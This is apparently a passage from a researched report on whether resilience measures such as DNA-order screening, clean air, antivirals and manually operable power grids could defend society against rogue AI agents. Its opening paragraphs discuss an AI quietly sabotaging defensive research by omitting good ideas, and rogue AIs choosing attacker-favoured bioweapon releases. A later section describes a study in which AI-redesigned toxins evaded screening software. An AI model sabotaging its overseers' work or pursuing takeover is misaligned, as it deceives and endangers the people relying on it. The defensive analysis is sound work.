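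Tom Davidson thought such sabotage would be risky for the AI. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, the company would have reason to be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant, and Davidson thought the company was unlikely to make the effort. The test would still be useful, but only while human experts can recognise a good defence.

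The size of the attacker's lead also matters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate rises, the leader pulls away. Suppose a rival starts a year behind. If both double their capability every year, the leader remains twice as capable. But if the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six and the third three, then after 21 months the leader has grown eightfold while the rival has not completed its first doubling. The leader is then more than four times as capable, and the rival's defences may no longer hold.

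### Rebuilding times and the attacker's choice

Even a good design takes years to install. If attacks double in strength every year and a water company can rebuild its controls only every three years, each new system must withstand attacks that, by the time it is replaced, are eight times as strong as when it opened. Buterin replies that the technologies that strengthen attackers would also speed up construction. Davidson argued in the debate with Kokotajlo that an AI takeover would also need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so defenders who were six months behind might still be in time. Neither argument covers an attack that uses existing infrastructure. Buterin also supports slowing down superintelligent AI, partly to give defenders more time.

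In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that a majority of good AIs might not defeat a minority of rogue ones, because the rogues could choose a form of attack that strongly favours the attacker. His prime example is biological weapons. An AI could develop them secretly and release them all at once, and the disease would spread exponentially while defenders looked for a cure. Human attackers hesitate partly because a pathogen may infect them too, but an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would not face that risk.

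This is a serious objection to the first premise, but it also counts against an autonomous defender. A defender that detects the attack only when people fall ill acts too late, whereas an air filter that is already running works from the first minute. Bengio's example therefore supports installing defences in advance, if people can install enough of them, and starting interdiction before the release.

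Uneven protection is also dangerous because the attacker can choose which domain to attack. otto.barten and Martin argue that winning in one domain could be enough for an attacker to break even a defence of many layers. A country whose hospitals could handle any epidemic might still lose to an AI that had gained control of its weapons. Yet a defending AI's owners would have to obey the law, a difficulty that hardening mostly avoids. A private company, for example, may have few legal options outside its clients' own servers, while the rogue agent can spread to any machine it can hack.

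In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd predicted that such defences would work against AI of roughly human ability but not against a superintelligence that could invent and plan far better than humans. He called them a stopgap that might gain months or years, which he thought could still be crucial.

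## Biological defence: screening, medicines and clean air

Biological weapons were Bengio's main example of an attack that strongly favours the attacker. But resilience also looks strongest against them, because a pathogen has to travel physically from one person to another and cannot study the defences against it. Pathogens can evolve, but a filter that removes small particles from the air will remove new strains as effectively as old ones, whether they come from an animal, a terrorist or a rogue AI agent.

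This is a large advantage, since finding the culprit can take years. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that when anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat, and investigators only later traced the deaths to a military plant. After someone posted anthrax to American offices in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, which their doctors could prescribe without knowing who had sent the letters.

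The number of people who could be behind a biological attack may be growing. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Screening DNA orders and customers

A human or AI that designs a pathogen on a computer still has to get it made. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies or print it on benchtop machines. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the companies as one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and biological capability. Screening orders at these companies is interdiction, but most of it follows a preset rule.

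Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack, a DNA company executive, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. This takes judgement, but it happens before any attack has begun, and staff can hold the order for as long as they need, so a rogue agent gains nothing from thinking faster than they do. The agent also has no laboratory or employer of its own, so the customer check may be a bigger obstacle than the sequence check.

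Gammack complains that companies follow these rules voluntarily, and that those that skip them may win the business. In the United States, government guidance was voluntary from 2010 until a 2023 executive order made screening a condition of research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). That order led to a framework in April 2024, and a further order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government web page.

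The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), lists the policy's requirements. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) with software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The benchtop machines must block any job that such software has not authorised. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

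The policy does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report (王, 2026), the biosecurity scholar Gigi Gronvall points out that the policy also applies only to new machines, and the bioengineer Drew Endy doubts whether NIST will get the money for its part. Congress could close the main gap with S. 3741, a pending Senate bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants legislators to merge it with a similar House bill early in the next Congress.

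The EU had no binding rule on gene synthesis screening in force at the end of 2026. The European Commission had included screening in its European Biotech Act, as a briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted. But the Act was still a proposal when a committee of Austria's upper house debated it on 7 October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). The British government's screening guidance, published in October 2024, asks suppliers to check orders and customers but does not require them to.

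National rules leave a large part of the market untouched, since ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 per cent. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the first target is met, nearly a fifth of suppliers might not screen at all. They also want policies that keep would-be attackers from learning which suppliers are lax.

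Researchers have already used AI to expose a weakness in screening software. The main evidence is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. They used AI to redesign known harmful proteins on a computer, so that the sequences looked different but might still work, and tested whether the software recognised them. Virtually all the redesigned sequences passed in a small first trial on a single toxin in 2023, according to The Tech (2025), and thousands passed in the larger study. The researchers then worked with screening providers to correct the software, which caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, GlobalSpec reported.

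These figures do not measure how often an attack would succeed. The 97 per cent covers only the sequences that the researchers judged most dangerous, so it isn't directly comparable with the result for the single toxin. Nobody made the proteins in this study either, and many might not have worked. But the corrected software still looks for relatives of proteins already known to be harmful. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the harder task is predicting harmful proteins that nobody has yet made. The software will also need regular, funded updates as design methods improve, according to the Hindustan Times article. Screening therefore depends on the third premise as well as the first, because the people who maintain it must keep up with attackers. They do not have to do so within hours, though, and the study shows that people can repair a flaw before anyone is known to have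 exploited it.

### Noticing an outbreak

If a pathogen gets past screening, the next task is to detect its spread. Infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material into sewers, often before they see a doctor, so health authorities can sample a whole city at its treatment works. The usual laboratory test detects the genetic sequence of a particular pathogen. In 2022 it revealed poliovirus in London's sewage, and the health service offered a polio booster to every child in the city aged one to nine, although no one there had been paralysed.

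A test of this kind misses a pathogen that nobody thought to look for. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads a sample of all the genetic material in the sewage, and software can then search for any sequence that becomes steadily more common from week to week. This could reveal an engineered virus that no database contains. But human viruses make up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage, so laboratories have to sequence an enormous amount of it to spot one while it is still rare, and few places do this routinely.

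The value of an early warning depends on how fast the disease spreads. Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. If it is 3 and each round of infection takes five days, cases triple every five days. A warning that comes ten days sooner then comes when the outbreak is one-ninth the size.

Sampling and sequencing can run automatically and raise an alarm at a preset threshold, but officials still have to judge whether the signal is real and then decide whether to close schools or hand out masks. Detection protects people only if it leads to a response, and officials would have less time to decide on one if an attack began in many cities at once.

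### Medicines that cover more than one virus

Most antiviral drugs act against one virus or a few close relatives. A broad-spectrum drug works against many, in one of two ways. It may attack a part that a whole family of viruses shares, such as the enzyme that copies their genes. Most changes to this part would cripple the virus, which is why the family shares it and why a new strain would find it hard to do without it. Or the drug may act on the patient's own cells, by blocking something the virus needs from them or by switching on their general defences. In either case, a doctor can prescribe it without knowing the exact strain or who released it.

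Remdesivir, which blocks an enzyme that several kinds of virus use to copy themselves, shows both the promise and the limits of developing antivirals before a pandemic. Researchers had already tried it against Ebola before Covid-19 appeared, so doctors could test it on Covid patients within weeks. In the main American trial it shortened the typical hospital patient's recovery from 15 days to 10, a useful improvement but not enough to have stopped the pandemic. Paxlovid, a more effective pill, grew out of a compound that Pfizer had designed against the SARS virus of 2003, yet regulators did not authorise it until December 2021.

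Drugs that act on the patient rather than the pathogen have a mixed record. In a trial published in 2023, one injection of peginterferon lambda, which switches on antiviral defences in the airways, roughly halved the share of Covid outpatients who needed hospital care. American regulators did not authorise it. Camostat, which blocks a human enzyme that the Covid virus uses to enter cells, did well in the laboratory but failed to help patients in several trials.

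Each antiviral works against few viruses because viruses have little in common. Antibiotics can kill many species of bacteria because bacteria share machinery that human cells lack, but viruses mostly use the machinery of the cells they infect, and a drug that shuts it down may harm the patient. About two dozen families of viruses infect humans, and no approved drug works well against more than a few of them. Even a drug for the right family may not work. The United States approved tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018 based on animal experiments, because nobody could ethically test it against smallpox in people. When researchers gave it to patients with mpox, a related disease, their sores healed no faster than with a placebo. Patients also have to take antivirals early, often within a few days of infection. A stockpile is worth having, but planners can't assume it will work against whatever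 an attacker chooses.

It is also hard to make a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses. Candidates against many strains of influenza, or against the group of coronaviruses that includes SARS and Covid-19, have reached early human trials, which test safety and immune response. None has yet shown in a large trial that it prevents disease across a whole family. The practical alternative is to develop a specific vaccine quickly once a new virus appears.

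In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine funder, proposed the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments backed. It aims to have a safe and effective vaccine ready for first authorisation and manufacture at scale within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. For Covid-19 this took 326 days, from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to Britain's authorisation of the first fully tested vaccine in December. Very little of that time was spent on design. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose after about two months, and trials took most of the remaining time. Faster design, including design with AI, would save only a few weeks, but prior research on vaccines for each virus family could let regulators require less new evidence.

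A vaccine candidate that already exists can enter trials much faster. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, on 30 January 2025, a vaccine trial started four days later because researchers already had doses to send. They had those doses only because scientists had known about the virus since the 1970s.

Funding falls short of this ambition. CEPI sought $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 plan, and donors pledged just over $1.5 billion at its summit in March 2022. The pace from 2027 depends on how much donors give to its next five-year plan. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can redesign mRNA vaccines more quickly than other kinds.

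Even a vaccine that arrives on day 100 can save most people only if something else has held the disease back in the meantime. With a reproduction number of 3 and five days between rounds of infection, 100 days allows 20 rounds, and a single case would lead to about 3.5 billion new infections in the twentieth round if growth never slowed. In reality the outbreak would slow well before then, as it ran out of people to infect and survivors changed their behaviour.

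### Respirators, ventilation and ultraviolet light

A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. The common N95 type must stop at least 95 per cent of test particles, and it filters airborne particles regardless of which virus or bacterium they carry. It works without a diagnosis or software, but people must own one, put it on before exposure and wear it properly. Governments can make sure in advance that people have respirators, particularly by stockpiling reusable rubber ones, which last for years in storage. In March 2020 the American health department admitted that it had about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks the country would need in a full pandemic.

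How people use masks matters as much as how well the masks filter. In a large randomised trial in Bangladeshi villages, Jason Abaluck and colleagues handed out masks and promoted their use, which raised the share of people wearing them properly from 13 to 42 per cent. Confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent. The villagers had cloth and surgical masks rather than respirators, and more than half did not wear them properly, so the trial provides little evidence of what good respirators could do if nearly everyone wore them. It does suggest that a filter's rating alone is a poor guide to how far infections will fall.

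Ventilation asks less of people. An infected person breathes particles into a room, and the concentration rises until the air system removes them as fast as they arrive. If the person emits S particles an hour into a room of volume V, and clean air replaces the room's air λ times an hour, the concentration settles at

C = S / (λ × V)

Raising λ from 2 to 6 cuts the concentration to a third, but the risk of infection may fall by less. In the standard model, someone who inhales a dose D becomes infected with probability 1 − e^(−D), so a dose of 1 infects about 63 per cent of people. Cutting that dose to a third lowers the risk only to 28 per cent. If the initial dose is 0.1, the same cut lowers the risk from 9.5 to 3.3 per cent, or to about a third. Clean air therefore reduces risk proportionally more for people in a large office than for someone who shares a small bedroom with a patient. It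 does little for two people talking face to face.

Opening a window and filtering the air both raise λ. Ultraviolet light does too, by making particles harmless while they are still in the air. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers have to point them away from people. Far-ultraviolet lamps, at about 222 nanometres, appear much safer because the outermost layer of skin and the eye's tear film absorb nearly all of their light, so they can be used in occupied rooms. In a room-sized chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues found in 2022 that such lamps cut the level of live airborne bacteria by 98 per cent, the equivalent of 184 air changes an hour, compared with about 12 in a typical hospital isolation room.

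No trial has shown a comparable fall in human disease. When researchers put a different kind of germicidal ultraviolet unit in the shared areas of Australian care homes, respiratory infections fell modestly at most, perhaps because residents also caught them elsewhere. Far-ultraviolet lamps also produce some ozone, which ventilation has to remove, and nobody has decades of data on their safety. Still, once a building has lamps or filters, defenders only have to maintain them, and they keep working during an attack that nobody has noticed yet.

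### When an outbreak shrinks

An outbreak shrinks when its reproduction number falls below 1. Suppose the number starts at 3, respirators cut spread by 50 per cent, and cleaner air cuts the remaining spread by 40 per cent. Either measure alone would leave the number above 1, but together they lower it to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 20 rounds of infection at that rate, there would be about an eighth as many new cases as at the start.

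The same two measures would not stop the spread of a more contagious disease. If the reproduction number starts at 8, they reduce it to 8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.4, and after ten rounds of infection each original case has led to more than 6,000 new ones. To stop growth, the measures must cut the reproduction number by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/R, where R is its starting value. Together they cut it by 70 per cent, which is enough for R = 3, where the threshold is 67 per cent, but not for R = 8, where it is 87.5 per cent.

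Even a 40 per cent cut in infections from cleaner air would be hard to achieve. If half of all infections happen at home and the other half in offices, schools, shops and trains, then equipment that prevents 80 per cent of infections in the public places prevents only 40 per cent overall. Buterin's estimate of a fourfold reduction, or 75 per cent, would require cleaner air in most homes too. Multiplying the effects of cleaner air and respirators also assumes that they are independent. If the people who wear respirators are mostly those who work in well-ventilated buildings, the measures protect the same people twice and leave others exposed, so the true figure could be above 1.

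Passive measures such as air filters could credibly stop the growth of an outbreak of an airborne disease about as contagious as the original strain of Covid-19, provided that governments have bought and installed the equipment beforehand. The equipment can work before anyone knows what the pathogen is or who made it, and does not need an autonomous AI to run it. For a disease as contagious as measles, it would slow the outbreak, but a society would still need medicines, vaccines or restrictions on contact to end it. Diseases that spread through water, food or insects would bypass the air filters, as would mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms that might persist in soil and water.

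### Several releases at once

Releasing one pathogen in many places makes the outbreak bigger without changing its reproduction number. If N people catch the disease at the start and R stays below 1, the total number of cases is N / (1 − R). With R at 0.9, an attack that infects 100 people in one city leads to 1,000 cases, and one that infects 100 people in each of ten cities leads to 10,000. Hospitals may struggle with the larger number, but air filters in one city work just as well when other cities are also under attack. Contact tracing and laboratory testing would be stretched, because the same national teams would have to cover all ten cities.

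The total number of cases depends heavily on how far R is below 1. If R were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same ten releases would cause 2,000 cases rather than 10,000. A design that only just gets R below 1 is therefore a poor defence against repeated attacks, even though it would bring each outbreak under control.

An attack with several different pathogens would be much worse. Filters and respirators would act on all the airborne ones at once, whereas five pathogens might need five vaccines, each with its own trials. But the defences would be reliable only if every pathogen stayed within the design basis. If each of five had an independent 20 per cent chance of exceeding it, the chance that at least one would do so is 67 per cent. The real chance could be higher, because an attacker who understood the defences would not choose pathogens at random. Patients might also catch two of the diseases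 together, and doctors would find it harder to tell from symptoms which drug to give.

An attacker who remains free can also repeat the attack. If new releases infect 100 people in every round of infection and R is 0.9, the outbreak levels off at about 1,000 new cases per round instead of dying out, and stays there until someone finds the source.

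## Infrastructure that works without its computers

Operators of a modern power station or waterworks use hundreds of computers to start pumps and switch power lines from a distant control room. A rogue agent that takes over those computers can do the same. Engineers can limit the damage by making the worst outcomes physically impossible and by keeping the means to run essential equipment by hand.

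These measures work before anyone knows who is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants advised the American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if a rogue agent was responsible, it might have spread too far for any response to work well. The participants made strengthening infrastructure before such a crisis one of their three priorities.

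### Making the worst event impossible

Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, developed a method for utilities called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). It assumes that attackers are already inside the system, whereas most computer security tries to keep them out. In *CCE Phase 1*, Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) tell users to assume that the attacker has every password, understands the equipment and can afford whatever the attack requires. The defence therefore does not depend on guessing how skilled a rogue AI might be at breaking in.

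The method has four phases. Suppose a water company keeps a treatment chemical in a tank, and a small industrial computer, the controller, runs the pump that fills the tank.

In the first phase, staff list the physical events that the company could not tolerate, discard those that nobody could cause through a computer, and score the rest by severity. Here the event is that the pump keeps running until the tank overflows and the chemical reaches workers or a river. Freeman and colleagues demonstrate the scoring on a real accident that involved no attacker. A power cut disabled a power station's control system, two oil pumps failed to start, and a steam turbine ran down without lubrication, which cost $12 million in repairs and $30 million in lost income. Each of six criteria gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, multiplied by a weight from 1 to 3:

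3×1 (area) + 3×5 (duration) + 3×3 (breadth) + 2×3 (confidence in the repaired system) + 2×1 (safety) + 1×3 (cost) = 38

The maximum is 70, so the accident scores 54 per cent. The score leaves out how likely the event is, which suits a threat with no track record, but the weights are still a matter of judgement.

In the second phase, staff map everything the overflow depends on, including the controller, the level sensor, the operators' screens, the wiring drawings and any contractor who can log in remotely. The map would be very useful to an attacker, so Freeman and colleagues advise companies to decide how to protect it before they start mapping.

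In the third phase, defenders study the same map from the attacker's side. To flood the tank, an agent would have to keep the pump running and make the screens show a normal level so that nobody intervened. It would need the controller's model and software, and a way in, such as the contractor's account. Freeman and colleagues compare the possible routes to the branches of a tree, and advise defenders to look for the trunk where the branches meet. Here, every route ends with the controller supplying power to the pump.

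The fourth phase removes the possibility of causing the overflow remotely. Freeman and colleagues suggest a separate float switch inside the tank that physically cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. The switch has no network connection, so no command can override it, and it works whether or not the company detects the agent. An attacker could then cause the overflow only by getting someone to tamper with the equipment in person.

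The float switch does nothing if the attacker turns the pump off and lets the tank run dry. That event needs its own remedy, so the method protects a company only against events its staff thought of. Some remedies also mean giving up the convenience the company bought its computers for. Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) describes an invented country whose electricity substations have new computer-managed batteries, which power the switches and communications when the grid fails. The attacker changes the charging settings so that the batteries run down, hides this from the operators, and then disconnects the substation. Recharging can take up to 24 hours.

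The laboratory recommends taking the battery manager off the network, fitting separate alarms and having staff check the voltage regularly. If the owners keep digital access to the batteries, it doubts they can rule out the attack completely without going back to purely electromechanical controls.

### Running the grid by hand

When prevention fails, staff can often operate the equipment by hand. The best-known test came on 23 December 2015, when attackers disconnected parts of three Ukrainian electricity distributors' grids within half an hour. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study for the American electricity industry. The attackers had been inside the companies' computer networks for more than six months, and they cut the power with the operators' own control software.

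The attackers also tried to hinder the recovery. They erased operators' computers, ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, interfered with backup power supplies and, in one case, flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. But crews could still operate the substations' switches by hand. Idaho National Laboratory counts roughly 53 affected substations and reports that field crews restored power in less than four hours.

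A year later, attackers disconnected a single, larger substation near Kyiv. More than 100,000 people lost power, CyberScoop reported, and switching to manual operation again helped restore it, this time in about 75 minutes. Investigators later found malicious software that could identify equipment on the network and send it commands by itself. In 2015 people had operated the controls remotely, but software of this kind can carry out the attack once it reaches the right network and is triggered.

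In both attacks, the equipment that carries electricity remained usable and the attackers did not keep striking, so the outages were short. Even so, the companies hit in 2015 were still operating under constraints two months later. After an attack by a rogue agent, crews might have to stay at the substations until someone removed the agent from the network.

Manual work becomes much slower when many sites fail at once. In the invented country, a visit to a substation takes at least three hours, and staff cuts have left only enough crews for a few sites at a time. If a company has ten crews and each visit takes three hours, restoring 53 substations takes six rounds, or 18 hours. A software agent might need almost no extra effort to attack 53 substations instead of ten, but the company needs more people and vehicles for every additional site.

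### Islands, black starts and spares

Part of a grid can separate from the rest and supply itself, which engineers call islanding. A hospital does this on a small scale when it switches to its own generator. A larger island has to keep supply and demand equal from the first second. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down, and the frequency of the current initially falls at a rate of about

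f × d / (2 × H) hertz per second

where f is the normal frequency (50 hertz in Europe), d is the shortfall as a share of the generators' capacity, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply full output. With a shortfall of 10 per cent and H at 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz a second. Many generators disconnect at around 47.5 hertz, so without correction the island would collapse after about four seconds. No human can react in time, but an AI is unnecessary as well, because a relay can follow a preset rule and disconnect some customers.

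If the whole grid fails, operators need a black start, which means restarting it without outside power. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps and controls before they can produce any. A few, often hydroelectric ones, can start from batteries or a small diesel generator. Operators use such a station to energise a power line and start the next station. They reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand never exceeds supply. They build several separately powered sections, called islands, this way and then join them.

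Spain and Portugal had to do this after the blackout of 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power in a collapse that took less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, summarises the final investigation. The cause was not an attack but a combination of factors, including poor voltage control and a cascade of generators disconnecting as the voltage rose. Preset rules made the blackout worse but also limited it. Devices that protect individual generators can bring down a grid if they all disconnect their machines at once, but automatic disconnection from France kept the failure from spreading across Europe, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

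By 15:30, three hours after the collapse, Spain had eight islands running from black starts. Portugal's transmission system was fully back after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 15 and a half, according to Power Peak Digest. Some of the first attempts failed, and certain lines kept disconnecting. The recovery was good, but conditions were favourable because France and Morocco could send power and nobody was sabotaging the work. If a rogue agent had switched lines off while operators were joining the islands, the operators might have had to start again several times while the substations' batteries ran down.

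Neither islands nor black starts help if an attack has destroyed equipment that nobody can replace quickly. The main worry is large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local networks. Idaho National Laboratory notes that they are heavy, hard to transport and often built abroad, and that one substation's transformer may not fit another. A new one can take two years or more to arrive. Spares can shorten the delay if there are enough suitable ones. In a 2012 test, American engineers moved three specially designed spare transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week.

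All these measures cost money while nothing is happening, and all of them decay.

| Measure | What it costs | How it decays |
|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Crews, vehicles, and switches and valves with handles | Valves seize, skilled staff retire and drawings go out of date |
| Islanding | Local power stations and relays, even when distant power is cheaper | Demand grows or a station closes, and the island no longer balances |
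| Black start | Fees to power stations for staying ready, and time lost to tests | Batteries weaken, fuel spoils and new settings change how machines behave |
| Spare transformers | Often several million dollars for a large unit, plus storage and transport | Oil and seals age, and the grid changes until the spare no longer fits |

Only regular exercises can reveal most of this decay in time. Digital Substation's analysis of the Iberian investigation calls for compulsory black-start tests every three years and after any significant change to a plant's voltage control or protection.

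### When all the backups fail together

In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software, reached the Danish shipping company Maersk. According to the company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Staff worked by hand in the meantime, and business volume fell by only 20 per cent. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million.

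Maersk's recovery depended partly on luck. About 150 of its servers stored the records of who could log in to which system. They constantly copied one another, so each was a backup for the rest. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

These servers were good backups against a fire or a broken disk, but not against a program that could reach them all. The difference is easy to calculate. If each of three backups fails 5 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

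0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or once in 8,000 demands. Now suppose that they also share a flaw, such as a common password, which disables all of them in 1 per cent of demands. The probability becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

or about once in 100. The shared flaw makes total failure about 80 times as likely. A fourth backup with the same flaw would barely change this figure, but halving the probability of the flaw would almost halve the risk. A company that keeps adding copies of the same backup is therefore wasting most of its money.

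The calculation still understates the risk when there is a capable attacker. An accident triggers the shared flaw only by chance, but an attacker who knows about the flaw can exploit it at will, so all three backups fail together every time. The attacker also needs only one successful method instead of three, and that method may work at the next company too. A rogue agent that could copy itself would gain even more, because every copy could use the discovery at once.

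The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 shows how a flaw shared by many sites can let one attacker damage them all. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, the attacker damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms. Every farm used the same brand of firewall, with a login page that was open to the internet and required no second proof of identity. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites. Many of the devices behind the firewalls still had their manufacturers' default passwords, so the attacker could log in and wipe them or install corrupted software, apparently with some automation. Where an operator's computer had a different administrator password, the attacker failed to guess it and the computer survived.

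The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating, because they could produce electricity without remote control. The attacker had enough access to threaten generation too, but analysts found that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. Automated security software interdicted a separate attack on a large plant that supplied heat to nearly half a million customers, detecting and blocking the destructive program without an autonomous agent hunting the attacker.

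An attack on a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents, became public only in August 2026. The attacker stopped its steam turbine and water treatment, but the operators responded quickly and the heat stayed on, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attacker got in through a private mobile network for industrial equipment, whose settings let any device contact any other. CERT Polska found that organisations across Poland commonly used the same settings, so other plants may have had the same weakness without their operators knowing.

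Analysts still disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group. The owners could replace the controllers and change the passwords without knowing who had attacked them.

Variety is the usual remedy for shared flaws, but it has drawbacks. If 30 sites use the same controller, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker finds a flaw that disables it, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing all 30. If half the sites switch to another make with an independent 1 per cent chance, the probability of losing all 30 falls to 1 in 10,000, but the probability of losing at least 15 rises to about 2 per cent. That trade is worthwhile if the country can cope with losing 15 sites but not 30. Variety also costs more, because staff must learn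 two systems and stock parts for both. Freeman and colleagues note that utilities often choose a single supplier to make work simpler for their field staff.

Even devices from different manufacturers may contain the same chip or software, so the safest backup is often one that works in a completely different way, such as a manual handle beside an electronic switch.

### Keeping the skill to use the handle

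Manual controls are useful only if operators know when to use them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work through which operators learn, and leaves them the rare emergencies that demand the most skill. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' ability to handle the controls remained fairly good, but many had trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the computer. If the same is true of power station crews, they may still be able to close a switch but choose the wrong one.

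AI may take over judgement as well as routine work. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, propose agents that detect attacks, respond to them and help systems recover, passing only ambiguous or high-impact decisions to humans. Those humans would then have less practice but still have to handle the hardest cases. There is early evidence from medicine that skills can decline in this way. A 2025 study found that after four Polish clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate without it fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may explain part of the fall.

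Using one AI model for everything would also create a new shared weakness. If the same model ran the pumps, watched for intruders and directed the recovery, an attacker who learned to deceive it could defeat all three at once.

Utilities can preserve the skill of manual operation by regularly running parts of their plants by hand, with the AI switched off. That means paying people to practise work that is otherwise automated. Because the practice costs money every year but is useful only in an emergency, many utilities will probably let it lapse unless a regulator requires it.

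## Using non-agentic AI to build defences

The argument for relying on resilience assumes that people using non-agentic AI can build and maintain the defences. They have to find a weakness or a design, check it, and deploy the result. An AI agent could help with any of these steps, but society needs one only where people using non-agentic AI would be too slow or not good enough. By late 2026, agents did much of the work of finding software weaknesses, while people did most of the checking and decided what to install. In medicine, AI has sped up design, which was already quick compared with the other steps.

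### Finding flaws and fixing them

The clearest public test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Organisers planted flaws in open-source software, and teams built systems to find and fix them. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second, the rules prohibited human interaction. Every entrant was therefore an autonomous agent with one narrow task.

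Such a system typically feeds a program malformed input until it crashes, a technique called fuzzing, and uses a language model to work out where a crash is likely. The input that causes the crash proves that the flaw is real. The model then writes a patch, and the system rebuilds the program, runs its tests and replays the same input to see whether the program still crashes.

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the seven teams together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found only 37 per cent. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Each success cost about $152. The final used $359,000 of computing, including $82,000 for language models,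 according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. In a further search that ended in March 2026, the teams found 83 vulnerabilities in real software, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

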